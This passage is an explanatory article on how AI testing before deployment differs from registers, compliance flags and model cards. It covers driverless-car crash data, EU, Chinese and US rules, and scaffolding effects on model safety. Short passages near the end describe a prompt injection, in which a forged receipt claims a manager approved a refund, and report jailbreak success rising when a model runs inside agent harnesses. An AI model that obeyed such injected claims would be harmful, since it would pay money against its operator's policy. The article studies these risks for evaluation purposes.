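# Testing an AI system before deployment, and how that differs from registering it

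## What is the difference between testing an AI system, registering it and describing it in a model card?

In an AI evaluation, or test, someone runs a specified model or system on specified cases and scores what it does. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before people start to rely on the system, and companies and regulators use the result to decide whether to release a chatbot or a driverless car, and with what limits. Much of what the public can read about AI systems comes instead from government registers, declarations of compliance, incident reports, and the documents that developers publish alongside their models. Readers can easily mistake these for test results, because some contain counts and rates that look like scores, and others contain real scores for something other than the product that a customer will use.

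### Model, system and configuration

People use "model" and "system" almost interchangeably, so when someone claims to have tested one of them, it can be unclear what they tested. A model is the trained network alone, which takes an input and returns an output. A system is the product people use, which combines a model with its instructions, tools, data, safeguards and surrounding software. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harmful output or action, such as a filter on what users type or a cap on what the software may spend. The configuration is the exact set of components and settings that make up a system at a given time. If two shops rent the same model and write different instructions for it, they run two systems. If one of them later rewrites its instructions, it still has the same product under the same name, but in a new configuration.

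Official definitions are looser than this. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, adopts one that covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A bare model arguably fits that definition as well as a finished product does, so the definition doesn't help a reader work out which of the two somebody tested.

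Often the model and the product also come from different companies. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) use "provider" for a company that makes a general-purpose model available to others, and "deployer" for a company that builds the model into an application. One of their examples of a deployer is Klarna, a payments company whose customer assistant runs on OpenAI's models. The provider can foresee little of what deployers will do with its model, while the deployer is close to the users. Raman and colleagues therefore give each of them separate duties, and they distinguish disclosure (telling others facts about the system) from evaluation (finding out how it behaves). They also point out that harm can arise well downstream of the model. For example, speech recognition makes more errors for speakers of African American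 Vernacular English. A test of the model alone can detect those errors, but their effect on a defendant depends on whether a court files the transcript as an official record.

The term "pre-deployment" can also be unclear. The glossary that Schwartz and colleagues use defines deployment as the phase in which a system goes into operation, which doesn't require a paying customer. If a developer's own engineers use a new agent to write code on company machines, the developer has already deployed it. A test a month later, just before launch, would come before release but after deployment. Anyone who describes a test as pre-deployment should therefore state whether it came before internal use or only before release to outsiders.

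### What each record can establish

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent built on another company's language model. The agent answers customers, looks up their orders and can issue refunds within a written policy. It is an agent, and not just a chatbot, because it uses tools to carry out its decisions, including paying refunds.

Registration means entering a system or its developer in an official list, with the details the list asks for. A reader of the entry learns that somebody declared the system. Conformity assessment goes further, since it is the procedure by which a provider or an outside body establishes that a product meets legal requirements. It may or may not involve tests, depending on the law. Outsiders often see only its outcome, a mark on the product or a "yes" in a database, which shows them that someone has asserted compliance. Schwartz and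 colleagues define testing and evaluation as a way to determine that a technology meets its specification and requirements and that it is sufficient for its intended use. A shop's refund agent could meet every requirement on a regulator's list and still handle refunds badly.

Model cards come closest to an evaluation. Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed them in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, as short documents to accompany trained models. In a model card, or a system card for a whole product, the developer describes what it has built and usually reports selected test results. A reader learns what score the developer reports. That score may be accurate, but it applies to whatever the developer ran, and the developer of the shop's model has probably never seen the shop's refund policy.

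The table sets out what the four kinds of record might contain for the refund agent. All the entries are made up.

| Record | Possible content | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry | Shop's name, agent's name, purpose "customer service", date | Someone declared the system |
| Compliance flag | "Meets applicable requirements: yes", with a manager's signature | Someone asserted that the shop met a duty |
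| Model card entry | 91% on a public set of customer-service tasks | The model's developer reports this score for the model, in the developer's own set-up |
| Evaluation record | The configuration of 3 March (model version, instructions, refund tool, payment cap) paid 6 of 200 refund requests that the policy forbids | This configuration did this on these cases |

Only the evaluation record includes information about refunds, and it covers only the kinds of request that were among the 200. If the shop changes the instructions in April, the March result still describes the old configuration.

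### Three sources of data on driverless cars

Companies have filed public records about automated driving for more than a decade, and outsiders have drawn conclusions from them that the records cannot support. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a position paper by Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), uses this as its case study. The paper includes no experiment or crash-rate estimates, so its argument has to rest on what the driving records contain.

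California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required disengagement reports since 2014. A disengagement is, roughly, an occasion when the automated mode shuts off because it has detected a failure, or when the safety driver takes over because safety requires it. Companies with testing permits report their disengagements and mileage once a year. The latest reports cover more than 9 million miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), but they omit simulation, private roads, driving in other states and everything a company does under a deployment permit. Under the state's 2018 rules, only a deployment permit allowed a company to charge passengers for rides, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026),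 so the disengagement reports did not include paid rides.

The DMV states that it did not design the reports for comparisons between companies, but journalists have used them that way. When the reports for 2020 appeared, Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, ranked companies by miles driven between disengagements and put Waymo (about 29,945) just ahead of Cruise (about 28,520). Both companies had rejected the metric a year earlier, according to Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020). Kyle Vogt, Cruise's technology chief, called it a "myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial service. His remark deserves some weight because Cruise's figure had just improved by 134% in a year, so he had good reason to promote it.

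The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, collects crash reports instead. Under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, in force since 2021, named manufacturers and operators must report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused injury or certain property damage. The agency wants prompt notice of possible safety defects so that it can investigate and enforce the law. It does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they travel, and it warns readers that the published counts are not adjusted for either. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential three fields that readers need to tell which configuration crashed and in what conditions: the version of the automation feature, the narrative of the crash, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design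 domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather for which its maker intended it.

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, divided the company's crashes in the federal files by the 7.14 million miles its vehicles drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They compared the results with rates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's vehicles had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles against 2.80 for humans, a reduction of 80%, and 2.1 police-reported crashes against 4.68, a reduction of 55%. The researchers adjusted the human injury rate to include crashes that people never reported; without that adjustment, the reduction is 71%. Waymo's rates are based on only four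 injury crashes and fifteen police-reported ones, so the 95% confidence interval for the 80% reduction is wide, from 44% to 96%.

This is much better evidence than a disengagement count, but it does not test a single system, because Waymo changed its vehicles and software over the several years the study covers. The study is also retrospective, and Kusano and colleagues state that such a study cannot establish whether a system is safe before it goes into service. Before launch and before each update, a company can only predict performance, using methods such as simulation.

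### Four mismatches

Lin and colleagues name four ways in which the step from such records to a claim about a system can fail.

In a construct mismatch, the event that people count is not the capability they care about. A disengagement depends on both the car and how readily the safety driver takes over. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, though it may well be more careful. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that fewer reported crashes mean better driving only if somebody has first established the link between crashes and safe driving.

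A fleet that drives more has more chances to crash, and a chatbot with more users has more chances to give a bad answer. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reviewed 736 crashes on public roads and judged that police would probably have taken a report in only 22% of them. Of those, 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). Waymo had the most crashes, but it had driven about 50 million miles without a driver, and the researchers found that its rate for the 64 crashes in driverless operation was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Mileage was not available for the other companies, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

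The same study illustrates the domain mismatch, because its results differ by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the 68% figure combines a rate 76% lower in Phoenix, one only 35% lower in San Francisco, and one 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The service that Kusano and colleagues studied kept to surface streets with limits up to 50 miles per hour and did not operate in thick fog or heavy rain. A claim about driverless cars in general, or about Waymo on motorways in a storm, needs other evidence. The abstract of the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, limits the results to the vehicles that the researchers studied.

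The last of the four, capture, concerns how an event gets into the data, and is probably the hardest to spot from outside. NHTSA notes that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for its customers to call. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes subtler problems in the federal files. Waymo marks a driverless trip by entering "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered "Remote". An analyst who selects "None" to study driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 therefore gets 456 incidents, 455 of them Waymo's. In crashes involving human drivers, a tow suggests serious damage, but a fleet operator will also tow a car that merely cannot resume driving itself. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did.

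Differences in which crashes get recorded can reverse a conclusion. Kusano and colleagues discuss a 2024 analysis by Cummings that put Waymo's crash rate at four times the human rate. It compared every incident Waymo had to report, including those with trivial damage (16.5 per million miles), with crashes that human drivers had reported to the police (4.1 per million). People leave about 60% of damage-only crashes unreported. Cummings also mixed supervised trips with driverless ones, so her analysis and Kusano's do not cover the same driving, but the unequal thresholds alone would raise the ratio. As Waymo employees, Kusano and colleagues have an obvious interest in this argument. However, IIHS, which has no stake in Waymo, tried to apply the same threshold to both sides and reached a conclusion that supports theirs.

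### The evaluation contract

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect the evidence with the claim, rather than a metric or benchmark. The evaluator settles it before interpreting any data. Under the contract, evaluators start from the claim, or from the decision that depends on it, and work back to the evidence they would need, whereas most people start from whatever the logs contain and ask what it might prove. The contract has five requirements for the four mismatches because it splits the capture problem in two.

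Suppose the shop in the invented example wants to claim that its agent pays fewer improper refunds than its human staff do. It would have to write down something like this:

- The construct is money paid out against the written policy. A count of customer complaints would not represent it.
- The exposure is the number of conversations in which a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, for the agent and for the staff separately. If the shop passes the awkward customers to humans, the two rates are not comparable.
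- The domain is, say, customers who write in English through the website, outside the Christmas season.
- For capture, the shop has to explain how it finds out about an improper refund. Customers who receive money by mistake seldom complain, so it would need to audit a sample of payments.
- Under governance it names who holds the logs, who chose the human baseline, and who outside the shop can check the analysis.

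Governance is awkward because the operator usually has the best data and also the most to gain from a good result. Lin and colleagues would not exclude operators, since the study of 7.14 million miles would have been impossible without Waymo's mileage. They ask for openness about definitions and methods, and for independent replication where possible. They also want companies to plan for evaluation before launch, because some information can't be recovered if nobody recorded it at the time. For example, if a shop does not log which instructions were in force when its agent paid a refund, it will not be able to work that out a year later.

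Lin and colleagues call their proposal conceptual and leave open how well it carries over from driving to other fields. It sets no thresholds, so two evaluators could fill in all five parts honestly and still disagree about whether a human baseline is close enough to count. They also wrote it for data from systems already in use. A pre-deployment test can go wrong in the same ways, but some problems are easier to avoid and others are harder. The tester chooses the cases, and so knows the denominator before the first run, and sees every outcome, including the mistaken refund that no customer would mention. But the test doesn't include real customers, who will ask for things in ways that nobody at the shop thought to try.

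### What compliance records are good for

Regulators can fairly reply to much of this criticism that they collect the records for surveillance and accountability and never offered them as evaluations. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA describes companies' crash reports as a primary source of information about potential defects, and Lin and colleagues accept that such data remain valuable for detecting incidents and improving systems.

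The California State Assembly's paper describes an October 2021 crash in which a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The company reported the crash, the DMV revoked its permit, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The car's diagnostic software could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. It had shut down the driving system, and the car struck the sign within two and a half seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles. To find the fault beforehand, a tester would have needed a test case that reproduced several rare numerical errors at once, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing such a case.

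In the other case, in October 2023, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV took away the company's permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never got its driverless permit back. The case was partly about the company's honesty, which no test of the car would have measured. The permit also gave the regulator something to withdraw. Similarly, an official who hears of trouble with the refund agent could find out whom to call from a register entry, but not from a score of 6 in 200.

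But surveillance only works if the regulator asks for the right information. Driverless cars had been stalling in San Francisco traffic for years, and the California DMV learned of it from social media and the news because its forms had no place to report it. The rules the state adopted in April 2026 replace disengagement reports with reports of stalled vehicles, system failures and total mileage during both testing and paid service, and of hard braking during testing. Separately, companies must provide evidence before launch. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase and prepare a safety case, a structured demonstration that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The mileage requirement sets only an amount of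 driving, so the safety case has to provide most of the proof that the vehicle is safe.

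## What do registries and disclosure rules require anyone to have tested?

Laws on AI usually treat declaring a system and testing it as separate duties. A company may have both duties or only one, and sometimes one company must test a model while another must register the product built on it. The table compares nine sets of rules from the EU, China and the United States.

| Rules | What someone files | Must anyone test? | Where do the results go? | Model or system? | Who checks? |
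|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | Names, purpose, status, declaration of conformity, instructions | Not under the registration rule | No field for them, but the instructions must state a tested accuracy level | System | Authorities can follow up; no approval of the entry |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Technical documentation | Yes, before launch | Into the documentation, which the public does not see | System | Usually the provider itself; an outside body in some cases |
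| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | A report on each model, to the EU's AI Office | Yes, for companies that sign | To the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Model | The company, outside evaluators (with exceptions), the AI Office |
| China, full filing | Security assessment and supporting papers | Yes | To the regulator | Public service, including its model | Cyberspace authorities |
| China, registration of a service that calls a filed model | Details of the service and the model | No single national test for this track | Depends on the local office | Service | Local cyberspace office |
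| US federal inventory and memorandum M-25-21 | A yearly list of AI uses | Yes, for high-impact uses | They stay with the agency | System in a particular use | The agency itself |
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report at each release | The developer must carry out the assessments in its own framework | Summaries go public | Model | The developer; the attorney general can sue |
| New York State, RAISE Act | A registration, and documents like California's | Much as in California | Much as in California | Developer and model | A state office |
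| New York City, Local Law 144 | Nothing; the employer posts an audit summary | Yes, a yearly bias audit | A summary goes public | Hiring tool | An independent auditor; a city department enforces |

### The entry in the EU database

Most duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, schooling and policing, or AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Under the Act, a provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, even if someone else made the model inside it.

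*Article 49*, the registration rule published online by the European Commission, requires providers of Annex III systems to register themselves and their systems before launch. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

The invented shop's refund agent would not appear in the database, because Annex III does not list refunds. If the shop also bought a tool that ranks job applicants, the tool's maker would have to register it and fill in the fields that the European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists. These are contact details, the trade name, the intended purpose, a concise description of the inputs and operating logic, whether the system is on the market, and in which countries. The maker would also upload its declaration of conformity, the instructions for use, and any certificate from an outside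 assessor. There is no field for a test report, a score, or the model that the tool runs on.

A test result can still get into the database through the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must state the level of accuracy against which the provider tested the system, including the metrics, and any known circumstances that may affect that accuracy. A shop considering buying the hiring tool could therefore find an accuracy figure in the attached instructions, but it would not necessarily learn which applicants the maker used as test cases, or how many.

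Entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers of these systems also leave out the operating logic, the certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions, so the database contains the least information about testing where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty.

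The database also covers Annex III systems that their providers say are not high-risk. The Act allows this exemption if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a standard format. The Commission proposed dropping registration for these systems in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The final law, which EUR-Lex published in July 2026, keeps the requirement as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shortens the form. Providers must still name the exemption they rely on but no longer have to summarise their reasons. They must write down the full assessment before launch, and national authorities can ask for it.

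### The separate duty to test

The testing duty is in another part of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test high-risk systems before they reach the market. The testing must identify suitable ways to manage the risks and ensure that the systems perform consistently for their intended purpose. Providers must choose metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" suited to that purpose beforehand. Because the duty applies to the system, a score for the model alone would not be enough.

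The Act does not set the thresholds. The maker of the hiring tool might allow it to wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, while a competitor might allow 15%. Both would meet the requirement to define a threshold in advance, though each would also have to defend its number as appropriate. Defining the threshold first is still useful, because a company that chooses it after seeing the results can choose one its tool already meets.

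The evidence goes into the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the version of the system and of relevant software, the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics, with an explanation of why they are appropriate. It also requires the test logs, along with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. This is much closer to a record of a tested configuration than the database entry is. But the documentation is for authorities and outside assessors, and the public has no general right to read it. Under the Omnibus, small and mid-sized companies may supply it in simplified form.

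Before launch, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of Annex III systems other than biometric ones do this alone. The provider verifies its own quality management and checks its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements, according to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex. Because that documentation must include signed test reports, a declaration of conformity implies that somebody tested the system, but not that anyone outside the company has read the reports.

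Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need an outside assessment. A provider that has fully applied official European standards can either assess the system itself or use a notified body, which is an organisation authorised to assess products. If those standards do not exist or the provider has not fully followed them, it must use a notified body. The Commission can later extend assessment by notified bodies to other Annex III systems.

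A notified body also starts with the paperwork, but under the European Commission's *Annex VII* it may demand further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can get full access to the test data where relevant. It can get access to the trained model only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and given reasons for its request. An outside certificate is therefore better evidence than a self-declaration, though it may still be based on tests that only the provider ran.

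For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The Omnibus clarifies that adding AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside assessor. If the product law lets manufacturers that follow official standards assess their own products, they can still do so if they also follow standards covering the AI requirements.

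Companies that build on someone else's technology often lack the access they need to test the result. Under the Omnibus, if a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing on the information and access they will give. Member states can fine companies that breach these requirements.

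### When the EU duties begin

The Omnibus moved the testing duty for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the one for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed both because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not yet in place.

The start date for registration is less clear. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers. It did not postpone Section 5, which contains the registration rule. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71*, an unofficial copy of the rule that sets up the database, gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. A press report relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* said that registration appeared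 to have moved to the second half of 2027, but that the unchanged article could mean companies were already bound. The later date is easier to apply because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, but the legislators did not write that date into the registration rule.

Many systems will also be exempt from the testing duty for some time after it begins. If a provider lawfully launches its hiring tool in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling copies of the same type and model. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A hiring tool could therefore be legally on sale in 2029 without ever having gone through the test that the Act describes.

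### The EU's code for general-purpose models

Under separate rules in the AI Act, providers of large general-purpose models must evaluate those that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In July 2025 the Commission released the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which CSET analysts at Georgetown University describe as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more specific about the quality of a test than the rules for high-risk systems are. According to the Omnibus, though, signing a code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

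The chapter expects evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Suppose that a company tests whether a model can break into computer networks:

- If the model fails only because a tool in the test kept crashing, the result lacks internal validity. It reflects a fault in the test.
- If the model succeeds on a practice network with no defenders, the result may lack external validity, since real networks often have them.
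- If another team with the same code, data and settings cannot get a consistent result, the test is not reproducible.

These terms come from older sciences, and evaluators are still working out what they require for AI. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the research institute RAND, draws on practice in fields including psychology, economics and biology, and covers how to design, implement, execute and document a test. A company can therefore promise all three qualities in good faith while evaluators disagree about whether it has delivered them.

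The Code also requires serious elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance. A model that looks harmless when a tester asks it one question may be able to do much more with a search tool and fifty attempts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies must use at least state-of-the-art methods, which can include extra computing time, tools, better prompts and further training. The elicitation must match both what potential misusers could do and the context in which the company expects people to use the model.

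The Code refers to expected use, which brings it somewhat closer to testing real products, but the company still tests the model itself. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: a company may skip this step if others have already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

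Companies send their results to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, in a report on each model. They publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so an outsider may know that a company has signed the Code but be unable to see the results for a particular model.

### China's two tracks

China's rules come closest to prescribing a test. The country's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

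A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, sets numerical requirements for the assessment. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political content and discrimination to unreliable answers. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a similar sample that it should answer. Without the last requirement, a chatbot could pass by refusing everything. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025.

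These are real tests with a fixed pass mark, which neither the EU database nor the Code provides. But they mostly measure whether the content is acceptable to the authorities, and would not show whether an agent follows its refund policy. A 90% pass mark also allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and a company that writes its own question bank can partly control how hard the questions are.

A service that directly calls a model which has already been through this process only has to register with the local cyberspace office. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, distinguishes this "registration" from "filing". It reported in its notice on 2024 that 302 services had completed filing by the end of the year, and that 105 applications or functions had registered locally during the year. Registered services must display the name and filing number of the model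 they use.

The downstream service therefore faces a lighter procedure than the model did, though local offices may still ask for safety documents or tests, and their demands can differ. The national question bank was run on the model's original service, before a shop added its own instructions and gave the model a tool that pays out money. The filing number that customers see on the shop's website refers to the test of that original service.

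### US federal agencies

The US government publishes yearly inventories of how its agencies use AI. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget added testing duties, in memorandum M-25-21, for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop any high-impact use that does not meet the requirements unless they have a waiver.

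Under the memorandum, tests should reflect the results an agency expects in the real world. Agencies often buy AI from vendors who will not show them the code or the model. They must then test it another way, for example by sending queries to the service and observing its outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Querying the service is the better check on what officials will use, because a vendor with the test data might run it on a different version.

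An inventory entry alone does not show that an agency has done any of this. The inventories that agencies published in December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses. Agencies classed 227 of them as affecting rights or safety, the category that carried testing duties under the rules of the time, so most entries described uses with no such duty. These figures predate M-25-21, so they do not show how well agencies follow it. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish their test results, and an agency's own chief AI officer can grant waivers. Outsiders can use the inventory to identify uses of interest, but they usually have to ask the agency for test results.

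### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, roughly the risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. With each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of one, they must publish a summary of the assessments they made under the framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

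The state holds a company to its own published promises but doesn't choose the tests or the pass marks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A demanding framework therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, which gives companies a reason to be vague, though customers and journalists can compare the frameworks. Companies may also leave out details to protect trade secrets or security.

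New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's approach but also requires developers to register from November 2026. The state will learn from the register which companies it should monitor. The shop with the refund agent would have no obligations under either law.

### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and notify applicants.

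The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit doesn't have to measure whether the tool picks good candidates. Under some conditions, an employer may rely on data from other employers that use the same tool, even though those employers' settings and applicants may be quite different.

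To study compliance, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 13 notices to applicants and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit that a determined visitor could find.

The study can't establish whether the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer that uses no automated tool doesn't need an audit, and it doesn't have to say publicly that it uses none. The city also defines the tools narrowly, so that, roughly, a tool counts only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or can override a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside other factors can decide that the law does not apply, and nobody outside the company can check this. Wright and colleagues call the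 result "null compliance", because the absence of an audit is consistent with both obeying and breaking the law.

A December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These cases are only potential, since the auditors faced some of the same uncertainty as the students, but the gap still suggests that the city's checks were not very thorough. Disclosure rules that depend on complaints work badly when applicants cannot know that a tool rejected them.

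### The case for registers

The New York City study also gives a good reason to have registers. Wright and colleagues had no list of employers that used the tools, so they could count the audits but not how many there should have been. A short compulsory entry from each employer ("we use this tool to rank applicants") would have supplied the second number. Although the entries would have contained no test results, they would have made the 18 reports much more informative.

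A regulator who hears of a fault in a hiring tool can also use the tool's registry entry to identify the right company and ask for its signed test reports. China's filing numbers could help trace a fault from a model to the services that use it. When a provider has to declare which exemption it relies on, authorities can pick out doubtful claims and demand the assessment behind them. The EU has made this harder by no longer asking providers to give their reasons in the entry.

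Registers also cost little compared with tests, so governments can apply them to systems that nobody could afford to examine in depth. But most entries will then describe systems that no outsider has tested. That seems a reasonable tradeoff as long as regulators use the register to decide what to test next, and buyers do not accept a registration number in place of a test result.

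## Does a score for the bare model hold for the deployed system?

Developers usually get the safety scores in their model cards by testing the model alone. The invented shop's customers would use an agent that combines the model with the shop's instructions, a refund tool, and software that selects the model's input at each step. The published score applies to this agent only if those additions leave the model's behaviour roughly unchanged.

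### What each addition can change

Operators can change a model's behaviour most easily through instructions, especially the system prompt, the standing text they give the model before any user writes. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models by passing questions through chains of four calls, varying only how sternly the instructions told the model to check for bias. The mildest wording changed accuracy on a bias test by no more than 4 percentage points. The sternest lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and by 22 in Mistral Large 2. Much of the loss came from questions whose answer was in the accompanying passage, because the models more often replied that the answer could not be determined.

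Retrieval gives the model text that the operator did not write. A customer could send the refund agent a "receipt" containing the sentence "the manager has approved this refund", and the model might treat the claim as true. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for agents, warns that software creates new risks when it mixes trusted instructions with outside data. Gringras left retrieval out of his experiments because a malicious document would have made it hard to tell what caused a drop in safety, so his results don't measure this effect.

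When a model has tools, misreading the refund policy can lead it to issue a payment. But tools can also come with limits that make the same model safer. OpenClaw, one of the agent frameworks that *ClawsBench* (2026) compares, lets an agent run only six commands on the computer without an approved exception, and each approval expires after 30 minutes.

A model's score can depend on how much of its earlier work the surrounding software keeps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games when the software discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. The score rose to 38.3% when the software kept the reasoning and summarised old messages.

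A scaffold, also called a harness, is software that calls the model repeatedly, splits up tasks, and passes results between calls and tools. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models alone with the same models inside five harnesses for scientific research. An automated attack that keeps rewording harmful requests succeeded on 2% of requests with GPT-5.5 alone and 38% to 60% with GPT-5.5 in a harness. With other models and other ways of asking, some harnesses made little difference or reduced compliance with harmful requests.

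### Six models and three scaffolds

In his main experiment, Gringras put the same questions to the same models with and without a scaffold. He publicly registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. He analysed 60,112 scored answers. The models were the February 2026 versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

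He used four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with rules for scoring them. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA for repeating common misconceptions. A mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. The fourth, from Anthropic, tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered in four set-ups:

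- In the direct set-up, the model received the question in a single call.
- In ReAct, it could alternate between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function that covered only the text of the question.
- In the multi-agent set-up, the model answered, the same model with different instructions criticised the answer, and the first could then revise it once.
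- In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each one separately, and combined the results.

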